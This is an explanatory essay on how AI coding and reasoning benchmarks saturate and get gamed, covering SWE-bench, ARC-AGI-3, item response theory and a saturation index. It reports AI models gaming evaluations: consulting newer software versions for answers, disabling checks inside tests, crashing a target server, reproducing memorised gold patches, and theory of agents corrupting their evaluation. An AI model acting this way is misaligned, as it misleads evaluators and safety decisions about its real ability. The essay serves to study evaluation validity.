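# Benchmark saturation and gaming: why AI test scores inform early and mislead near the top

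## What does a benchmark score measure, and what does it mean to game one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. Each task is called an item, such as one competition problem in a mathematics benchmark or one bug in a programming benchmark. The score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and some also use them in safety decisions. For example, OpenAI has tracked coding scores under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for monitoring dangerous abilities.

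A benchmark's items matter only as samples of a broader ability, such as repairing faults in real software. The benchmark's makers hope that models with more of that ability will score higher, and often they do. But a model can also pass an item without having the ability, or have the ability and fail because the item is faulty. Several researchers now suspect that such errors matter little while models fail most of the items, but matter a great deal once the best models come close to a full score.

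### How SWE-bench works

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took their items from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and programmers propose changes to the code in pull requests, often with new tests that check the change. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the candidates where at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it, which left 2,294 items.

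For each item, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the code has about 438,000 lines in 3,000 files. The model has to write a patch, which is a list of edits to the code. The harness, the software and environment in which a model runs and is scored, applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The fail-to-pass tests check the repair itself, and the pass-to-pass tests check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

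The gold patch is the programmer's original fix without its tests, and it changes 33 lines on average. The harness does not compare the model's patch with it, so a quite different fix can earn full credit. But much of the later trouble starts because the hidden tests came from the same pull request as the gold patch, and their author wrote them to check one particular solution.

The best model of 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the items. That left almost the whole scale as headroom, the distance between the best current score and the highest score a model can reach.

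Some of the failures came from defects in the benchmark, though. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the items, with three developers rating each. They rated two possible defects from 0 to 3: a description too vague to work from, and tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded an item if any one of the three gave either defect a 2 or higher. This removed 68.3% of the sample, which OpenAI thought was probably too many, and in August it released 500 of the remaining items as SWE-bench Verified. With the best harness available, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy items, but scores also rose within each band of difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible items rather than hard ones.

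Two later versions extend the design. Kabir, a developer working with the original team, built SWE-bench Multilingual because Verified covers only Python. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to provide harder items that were less likely to be in models' training data. Its gold patches average 107 lines across about four files. Staff rewrote the issues, added a list of requirements and, where it mattered, gave the names that the tests use. The benchmark has 731 public items and 276 from startups' private code. Scale AI, the company behind it, holds back another 858 to check for overfitting.

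| Version | Items | Where the items come from | An early score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 Python projects | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | the original set, after screening | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 42 projects in 9 languages | 43% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 731 | 11 projects in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript | 23.3% (GPT-5) |

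The SWE-bench website also lists a cheaper 300-item subset called Lite and a 480-item set, Multimodal, whose issues include images.

When Pro appeared in September 2025, the leading systems already scored above 70% on Verified, so Pro restored a lot of headroom. But *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's July audit, estimates that about 30% of Pro's items are broken too.

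A score also measures the model and harness together. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, ran GPT-5.4 on Pro's public items in two harnesses. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the model scored 50.5% with only a command line and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The gap was much wider for the smallest model in the same series, which scored 37.4% with the command line and 52.1% in Codex. Anyone comparing two published scores first needs to check whether the harness was the same.

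### Shortcuts and broken items

A shortcut is any way to raise the score without the intended ability. It need not look like cheating. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, an essay by shash42, a researcher who builds benchmarks, gives the example of multiple-choice tests. Test writers often make up the wrong options, and a model can then pick out the right one as the odd one out without reading the question. On MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, a model can get at least half the answers right without the image.

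An exploit is a shortcut that a model takes during the run, by looking up the answer or tampering with the scoring. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of past tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, they found that some models had consulted a newer version of the same software and some had disabled the checks inside a test. On a security benchmark, some models had crashed the target server instead of using the specific weakness the task called for. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as taking advantage of a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid, whether or not the model intended to cheat. Researchers also use the broader term "reward hacking" for scoring well in a way that the task's designer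 did not intend.

Contamination happens earlier, when a model sees the items or their answers in training. (Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" for answers that a model looks up mid-run, which are exploits in the sense above.) SWE-bench is vulnerable because its issues, code and gold patches are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only one item's identifier, reproduced details of the task and its gold patch word for word. OpenAI compares contamination to showing students the questions and solutions before an exam. Even students who don't memorise the answers will do better than those who never saw them.

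An item is broken if its scoring rejects correct work or its description omits something the scoring requires. In one item from the original SWE-bench, a user reports that the program ignores a setting. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code issues a warning with exact wording that the programmers chose in a discussion the model never sees. OpenAI judged the item nearly impossible to solve.

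Broken items are nearly impossible for a model that has only the intended ability. For example, one item in SWE-bench Verified concerns Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a new parameter with a particular name that the description does not call for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and OpenAI found that the model had recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter was added around Django 4.1. Broken items therefore lower the score of a model that works only from the description and raise the score of one that remembers the answer. They also put the attainable ceiling, the highest score that the intended ability alone can reach, below 100%.

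### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The worry that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target is much older than AI benchmarks. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. In a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published the next year, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

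Goodhart says he meant this as "a humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's own account adds that, while the people under a target adjust their behaviour to meet it, the authorities who set it also like to show success and may let manipulation pass when they notice it. An AI company that reports its own benchmark scores has a similar temptation.

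The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached his law at about the same time, from studies of how governments evaluate social programmes. He wrote that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should be tracking. One of his examples is very similar to a benchmark. In a teaching experiment in Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on how much pupils' test scores rose taught the answers to items from the final test. They defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

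Campbell thought that achievement tests could well be valuable indicators of general school achievement under ordinary teaching that aims at general competence. But he argued that "when test scores become the goal of the teaching process", they lose their value as indicators and distort the teaching as well.

Under Goodhart's law, read literally, a measure collapses when someone applies pressure to it, while under Campbell's, corruption grows with use. Neither law makes failure depend on how high the score already is. Yet developers treated SWE-bench Verified as a target almost from its release, and OpenAI still credits it with "a strong signal of capability progress" in that period. The claim that benchmarks fail mainly near the top needs a separate argument.

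### The argument in three steps

When the best score is far below the ceiling and nobody has found the shortcuts yet, a gain in score mostly reflects a gain in ability. The first SWE-bench results fit this pattern. Claude 2 wrote a patch that the harness could apply for only 43% of the items, so it had a lot of basic programming to learn before anything subtler could matter. It also had little chance to cheat during a run, since it received the issue and some retrieved files and returned a patch. To check for memorization, Jimenez and colleagues compared items from before 2023 with later ones, which models were less likely to have seen in training. Most models did about equally well on both. The exception was GPT-4, which the team had tested on only a quarter of the items.

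Capable models then find the shortcuts, sometimes during the run itself. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can look in places that Claude 2 could not, and Hamin and Edelman expect that better problem-solvers may discover new ways to cheat. Models can also learn shortcuts during development. Benchmark makers sometimes dismiss a shortcut because no current model uses it, which shash42 argues is reasonable only for the scores at launch. If the benchmark succeeds, developers will tune their models against it, and both people and training methods tend to find the easiest way to raise the score.

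Meanwhile, the room for honest improvement shrinks until shortcuts explain most further gains. In an invented benchmark of 100 items, 10 are broken so that a model can pass them only by using a shortcut. A model that climbs from 20 to 40 may have done so entirely by ability. But if a model reaches 88 by ability and its successor scores 94, at least four of those six extra points must come from shortcuts, because ability alone can't raise the score above 90. OpenAI, which stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, similarly says that gains in the benchmark's last phase increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

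The weak point in the opening supposition is the word "yet". If a multiple-choice test has options that give away the answer, the shortcut exists from the day of release. A weak model may learn it long before it has any of the intended ability, in which case the distortion comes early. If evaluators repair the broken items and close the loopholes before models learn to exploit them, the distortion may never come.

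### Scores too close to tell apart, and scores that mean something else

People often use "saturated" for two different problems near the top of a benchmark. One is that scores no longer separate the best models. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies AI evaluation, calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are no longer statistically distinguishable and their scores approach the ceiling that models reach in practice. It separates this from stagnation, where models bunch together well below the ceiling and may yet spread out again. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), which studies what makes benchmarks saturate and proposes an index for it, similarly argues that scores within a narrow range give little guidance for choosing between models.

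The other is distortion, where scores no longer measure the intended ability, though they may be easy to tell apart. If one model solves 40% of the items itself and a weaker one reaches 60% by looking up answers, the benchmark has enough resolution to separate them but ranks the weaker one higher. Conversely, two models can score 95% and 96% entirely by ability, so neither score is distorted, but the difference between them may be chance.

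Saturation and gaming also need different remedies. Harder items separate the top models again, but they do not fix a test harness that leaves the answers accessible. Blocking access to the answers stops models from gaining points by looking them up, but it does not make it easier to distinguish a model at 95% from one at 96%.

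## When has a benchmark run out of room?

Exam designers faced this question long before AI researchers did. If every pupil gets an exam question right, or every pupil gets it wrong, the answers don't help distinguish strong pupils from weak ones. Item response theory, a branch of educational statistics, makes this precise by relating the probability of a correct answer to the person's ability and the question's difficulty.

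### Where an item is most informative

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It puts ability and difficulty on one scale, and the chance P of passing an item depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e (about 2.7), so the chance rises to 73% after one unit and 88% after two.

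Statisticians call the amount an item reveals about ability its information. In this statistical model, it equals P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing. Information is 0.25 when P is 50%, 0.0475 when P is 95%, and about 0.01 when P is 99%. When an AI model has a 99% chance of passing an item, a pass adds little information because a slightly weaker model would almost certainly have passed too.

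With n equally hard items, the information adds up to nP(1 − P). The standard error of the ability estimate, which is the typical size of the error that chance produces, is 1/√(nP(1 − P)). For 500 such items, as many as SWE-bench Verified has, it works out like this:

| Chance of passing each item | Standard error of the score | Standard error of ability | Extra items passed after gaining half a unit of ability |
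|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 points | 0.09 | 61 |
| 95% | 1.0 points | 0.21 | about 10 |
| 99% | 0.4 points | 0.45 | 2 |

Near the top of a benchmark, the standard error of a score shrinks, but the score increase from a given gain in ability shrinks faster, so models become harder to tell apart. If two models are half a unit apart in ability and the weaker one scores 50% on a 500-item benchmark, the gap between their scores is almost four times its standard error, so evaluators can be confident that it is real. If the weaker one scores 99%, the gap is only 0.7 times its standard error. Measuring ability at 99% as precisely as 500 items do at 50% would take about 12,600 items.

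The formula is symmetrical, so a benchmark is as uninformative when every model fails it as when every model passes. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, was close to universal failure in spring 2026. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The foundation learned more from reviewing 160 replays and reasoning traces than from the scores.

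Headroom is therefore different from information. When Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench, almost the whole scale was still above its score, but most items gave evaluators hardly any information about its ability. The benchmark's size made up for this. If all 2,294 items were equally hard, the standard error of ability at that score would be 0.15, which is lower than 500 items can give at a score of 95%.

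Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which lets them measure a wider range of models, but the number of items can then make scores look more precise than they are. Suppose that every leading model passes 450 of 500 items, and that one of these models has a 50% chance of passing each of the other 50. It scores about 95%, but only the 50 hard items help distinguish it from other leading models, and the standard error is 0.28 instead of 0.21. Some of those 50 may also be broken, as OpenAI found with some items in SWE-bench Verified.

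The Rasch model doesn't account for guessing. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores about 25%, so scores at the low end become uninformative around there rather than near 0%. The Rasch model also assumes that a single ability explains every pass. If an AI model looks up half the answers, the formula gives an ability estimate that looks precise but is too high.

### An index of saturation

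Item response theory requires each model's result on every item, but public leaderboards usually list only total scores. The EvalEval Coalition's *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* proposes an index that needs only those totals and the number of items.

The index builds on the coalition's distinction between saturation and stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling. Stagnation can arise because the models share a limitation, because the evaluation is noisy or because the benchmark is too coarse. The slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in ARC Prize's series, as an example of stagnation that can end after a breakthrough in model design. The researchers leave human performance out of the definition because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and because models can still differ from one another after they pass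 the human level.

The calculation starts with the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, both written as fractions. The researchers chose five because most of the leaderboards list about five to seven recent, highly capable models. It then has three steps:

Standard error of the gap = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

S = e^(−R²)

R is the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models, measured in units of chance error. The saturation index, S, is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call an index of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high, and they count benchmarks at either level as saturated.

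In an ordinary standard error, m would be the number of items, n. The researchers use √n instead and call it the effective size. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using n would make the errors on the largest ones so small that they would hardly ever look saturated.

The choice of effective size can change a benchmark's rating from low saturation to very high. Take a benchmark of 500 items on which the best model scores 81% and the fifth-best 78%, a difference of 15 items. With an effective size of √500, about 22, the standard error of the gap is 12 points, R is 0.25 and S is 0.94, which is very high saturation. With all 500 items, the standard error is 2.6 points, R is 1.18 and S is 0.25, which the researchers would label low.

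They work through five real benchmarks, and the last column below repeats their calculation with the full number of items:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index as published | Index with full item count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
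| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

The full count is correct if every item is an independent sample of the ability. But items often overlap, such as when dozens of programming tasks come from the same project, and then the benchmark holds less evidence than its size suggests. The effective size, √n, applies the same rule to every benchmark instead of estimating its overlap, and it can be very severe. The paper also gives a conventional test, under which two models are distinguishable if their scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. With the effective size, not even Humanity's Last Exam passes, at 1.23 standard errors, although the researchers describe it as having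 strong discriminative power. With the full count, LiveCodeBench, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam all pass. MATH-500 and LiveBench fail with either count, so the case for calling their top models indistinguishable is much stronger.

The index also treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests, although both models attempted the same items. Suppose that in the 500-item example the leader solves 30 items that the fifth model fails, and fails 15 that the fifth model solves. Only those 45 items help show which model is better, and the gap of 15 is 2.2 times its standard error, enough to pass the conventional test of statistical significance. The two totals alone would give a ratio of only 1.2. A benchmark can therefore look saturated on a leaderboard while its item-by-item results still separate the models.

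### Sixty benchmarks and six hypotheses

The researchers found 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard, then searched for others to fill gaps, such as in multilingual testing. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the final 60. By the published index, 29 of the 60 are saturated, including 14 that are very highly saturated.

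The team then tested six ideas about which benchmarks saturate faster:

| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks, compared with private test sets | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only, compared with multilingual | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only ones are more saturated but also older (48.9 months on average, against 32.9) |
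| Synthetic or hybrid, compared with human-written | All 60, by method of construction | Expert-written ones are less saturated at similar ages; synthetic ones are also low, but recent |
| Closed answers such as multiple choice, compared with open ones | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used | All 60 | A weak rise with age; no significant effect of use once age is taken into account |
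| Items built from templates, compared with varied items | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

The paper focuses most on age, and its abstract mentions saturation "rates increasing with age". The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the average index rises from 0.51 to 0.60. With so few benchmarks in each group, that trend is not statistically significant. But in a regression that considers all the properties together, age and the number of items are the most consistent predictors. The researchers suggest that developers keep optimising against a fixed target, which pushes the scores together, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. The regression accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index, though a model with so many factors and only 60 benchmarks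 can fit well partly by chance.

Part of the effect of size comes from the formula itself. In the example with scores of 81% and 78%, increasing the benchmark from 500 to 5,000 items lowers the index from 0.94 to 0.82 even if no model's score changes. More items do improve precision, as the Rasch model also implies, but the formula would have produced some of this correlation regardless of the models' scores.

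The result on private test sets is the easiest to overinterpret. The researchers reject the idea that hiding test items slows saturation, and advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone, but they had only four private benchmarks. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, the result would have just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

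A more basic limitation is that the index measures whether scores are close together, while a private test set mainly protects against contamination. Several good models can still reach 98% on hidden items without having seen them in training. The advice not to expect secrecy to separate models is therefore sensible, but the study provides no evidence on whether secrecy prevents contamination from inflating scores.

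The team also recorded known defects, such as contamination, wrong answers and ambiguous items, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. The defective benchmarks are more saturated, which fits the idea that models exploit flaws. But they are also much older, at 51.5 months on average against 30.9 for the others, so people have had longer to find their faults.

### How far to trust the count of 29

The researchers tested how much their results depended on how they calculated saturation. When they used the full number of items in place of √n, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label on the five-step scale from very low to very high. When they removed the number of items from the formula, 23.3% did. Even comparing the first model with the third, instead of the fifth, changed the label for about half of the benchmarks. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations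 between 0.88 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. The study is therefore decent evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the claim that nearly half are saturated depends heavily on the formula.

The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling, although the definition requires it. It uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index of the five worked examples, 0.99, even though its top models score only about 79%. The paper describes this as stagnation, but the index still puts LiveBench in the highest band. Even a 500-item benchmark on which the best model solves three items and the fifth-best solves one would have an index of about 0.96.

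High and low clusters call for different readings. On a benchmark of 1,000 equally hard items, the standard error of ability at 79% is only 0.08. Evaluators could detect a moderate difference there, so models that bunch together at 79% are probably about equally good at whatever the benchmark measures. At 99%, models of quite different ability would bunch together anyway. (The researchers point out that a cluster near the top can also be good news, if the benchmark is valid and the models have simply mastered the task.)

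Such counts also go out of date quickly. The paper lists ARC-AGI among the expert-written benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* showed ten models tied at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which gives an index of 1. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, the top five scores ran from 93.8% to 95.8%, which would count as saturated for any test size between 100 and 1,000 items.

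### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a benchmark can go from too hard to too easy. Its games have no stated rules or goals, so a model has to explore, work out what counts as winning and then plan. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before the launch, and people can solve all the games. The benchmark also compares the number of actions a model needs with the median for people who finished the same level.

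At the launch in March 2026, every leading model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 ahead at 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The leading scores then rose as follows:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
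| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns come from a dispute over the harness. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. The Decoder explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI tried keeping the reasoning and summarising older parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

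ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company so that comparisons would be fair. Since September it has reported results from both its standard harness and a provider adapter. The ARC Prize testing policy describes the standard harness as a minimal interface in which a model can carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter adds the company's own features for managing its model's memory. ARC Prize considers how models compare under identical conditions to be a different question from how well each one does with its own company's tools.

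Whether a benchmark has any room left can depend on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the highest effort scores best. With the adapter, they range from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the highest effort scores slightly below the third-highest. So only the standard harness results are much use for judging whether extra reasoning helps.

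The harness can even change which model comes first. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in a table that didn't mark the harness. The standard scores reverse that order. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives 79% for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) and quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

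In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The benchmark was not yet saturated in the EvalEval Coalition's sense, because the next best score in ARC Prize's table was 35%, which clearly separated the leader from everyone else. By mid-November, however, five models had scored between 97.46% and 100%. The benchmark could still distinguish between weaker models, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%.

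Some of the apparent suddenness comes from the percentage scale. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, OpenAI's successive models scored 0.43%, 7.78% and 62.7%. The increases are about 7 points and 55 points, so progress seems to have sped up sharply over the summer. On the Rasch scale, each increase is about 3.0 units. The conversion is rough, since ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the number of actions and the games are not equally hard. But it illustrates how steady progress can produce scores that stay flat, climb steeply, then flatten again.

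On the same scale, the score on a benchmark of equally hard items rises from 5% to 95% over 5.9 units. Gains of three units came roughly every two months between the spring and September, and at that pace the full rise takes four or five months. Progress then slowed on the standard harness, where GPT-6.2 gained only about 0.3 units over GPT-6. With the companies' own tools, progress was even faster, and a nearly perfect score came less than eight weeks after the 7.78% of early July.

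ARC-AGI-2 had lasted longer. ARC Prize announced it in March 2025, and that December the best verified commercial model scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). The top score reached 95.8% in November 2026. Entrants in ARC Prize's public contest made similar gains with programs that can run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year.

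## Why would shortcuts matter more late than early?

A rise as steep as the one on ARC-AGI-2 can come from more ability, more use of shortcuts, or both, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone. A small formula that treats the two separately helps identify what else must be true before we should expect shortcuts to matter most near the top.

### Splitting a score in two

Let G be the share of a benchmark's items that an AI model passes as the makers intended, and let h be the share of the remaining items that it passes by a shortcut. The score S is then:

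S = G + (1 − G)h

If a model solves 60% of the items as intended and uses shortcuts to get a quarter of the rest right, it scores 70%. The shortcuts inflate its score by 10 points, which is the term (1 − G)h.

When G and h change by small amounts, dG and dh, the score changes by:

dS = (1 − h)dG + (1 − G)dh

The first term is the contribution of ability. It includes the factor (1 − h) because learning to solve an item doesn't raise a model's score if the model was already passing that item by a shortcut. The second term is the contribution of shortcuts.

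The table below uses invented numbers to compare a step early in a benchmark's life with one near the end.

| | Early step | Late step |
|---|---|---|
| Items passed as intended (G) | 30% → 50% | 72% → 75% |
| Share of the rest passed by shortcut (h) | 2% → 3% | 10% → 50% |
| Score (S) | 31.4% → 51.5% | 74.8% → 87.5% |
| Gain in score | 20.1 points | 12.7 points |
| Part of the gain from items passed as intended | 20.0 points | 3.0 points |
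| Part of the gain from items passed by shortcut | 0.1 points | 9.7 points |

Nearly all of the early gain comes from ability. In the late step, about three quarters of the gain comes from shortcuts. (The formula for dS, applied at the midpoint of the late step, puts their share at 83%, because it excludes ability gains on items that the model was passing anyway.) Someone who saw only the two late scores would think the model had improved about four times as much as it had.

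Evaluators can estimate the inflation by running the same model again with the shortcut removed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two scores the Mislead gap and reports gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 in its paired comparisons, where a full score is 1. If removing the shortcut changes nothing else, the gap equals (1 − G)h. A second run also helps when a model looks up an answer it could have worked out, a case the formula handles badly, because counting the honest passes in the original run would then underestimate the model's ability.

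### Why little headroom is not enough

The inflation can't exceed 1 − G, the share of items that the model can't pass as intended. Shortcuts could add at most 70 points to the score of a model that solves 30% of the items itself, and at most 5 points for one that solves 95%. As models become more able, there is therefore less room for both shortcuts and improvement.

If h stays at 20% throughout, the inflation falls from 14 points when G is 30% to 5 points when G is 75% and 1 point when G is 95%. The score rises by 80% of any true gain in ability, anywhere on the scale, so models with the same h stay in the right order. On these assumptions, a benchmark gets more accurate as models approach the ceiling.

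A high score doesn't guarantee that inflation is small. A model can score 95% by solving half of the items and passing nine tenths of the rest by shortcut. Inflation has to be small only if the model's ability is high, which is what the score is supposed to establish.

So the claim that distortion comes late needs two further premises:

1. Rising shortcuts: h is low in weak models and rises as models become more capable.
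2. Converging models: real differences between the best models shrink in proportion to what those models still can't do.

The words "in proportion" matter because scores near 100% are always close together. Suppose the stronger of two models uses shortcuts to pass 10% of the items it can't solve, and the weaker one 40%. The weaker model scores higher whenever its share of unsolved items is less than 1.5 times the stronger model's. If the stronger model solves 50% of the items, the weaker one scores higher if it solves more than 25%. If the stronger model solves 90%, the weaker one needs to solve more than 85%. A real lead of 5 points at 90% is therefore as hard to overturn as a lead of 25 points at 50%, so the closeness of scores near 100% doesn't by itself make the ranking easier to overturn.

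The argument assumes that models take more shortcuts as they improve and that the leading models converge in ability. The first premise is wrong if weak models already take shortcuts as often as strong ones, and the second is wrong if the leading models' scores remain far apart when evaluators remove the shortcuts.

A different formula comes from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, who model how much a single item helps to distinguish the best models:

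discriminating power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − z)

Here φ is a curve that peaks when the item's difficulty matches the capability of the leading models, much like the information curve in item response theory. The number z, from 0 to 1, represents how predictable the item has become through leaks into training data or developers' tuning. An item can lose its value because models have become too capable for it or because they have learned to game it, and the formula doesn't link the two. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data. In that case, contamination would inflate scores on the lower part of the scale first and leave the hard items relatively unaffected. This pattern is less plausible for SWE-bench, where the gold patches for hard items are as public as those for easy ones.

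### Why the two premises might be true

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) give an economic argument for why shortcuts would increase. They model an AI agent that divides limited resources among many aspects of quality, only some of which evaluators measure. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects. This result applies to weak and strong agents alike, so it doesn't explain why shortcuts would matter more late than early.

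The claim that shortcuts matter more late comes from a conjecture about a different kind of gaming, in which the agent makes its work harder to evaluate. While the agent has few resources, it gains so much from honest work that it has no reason to put any of them into gaming. As it becomes more capable, it gains less from additional honest work, and at some threshold it gains more from gaming. Wang and Huang call this a move from a Goodhart regime, where the agent exploits a fixed evaluation, to a Campbell regime, where it corrupts the evaluation. They analyze the threshold only partially and say they haven't proved it. They also assume that evaluation doesn't improve as agents do, so the conjecture wouldn't apply to evaluators who repair their benchmark with each generation of models.

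*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) treats competition between AI companies as a game. Each company divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. When extra investment brings diminishing returns, a company that is behind can gain more than the leader for the same money, so models converge and the top becomes crowded. Data from LM Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, show this pattern. Developers improved more in categories where they lagged, and the top became more crowded over time.

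But the same data showed that developers kept their particular strengths. Two models can be about equally good overall while one is clearly better at, say, repairing software, and a coding benchmark could still separate them. Votes are also only a proxy for ability, so they are indirect evidence of how many benchmark items the leading models can solve without shortcuts.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

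A benchmark score is a proxy, a quantity people measure because they can't easily measure what they want. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which selecting or optimising for a proxy can break its link to the goal.

Regressional Goodhart needs only a proxy that equals the goal plus random noise. Whoever picks the highest scores picks partly for ability and partly for luck, so the winner's ability is usually lower than its score suggests. If ability and noise are independent and follow bell curves, the expected share of a model's lead that is real is:

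variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

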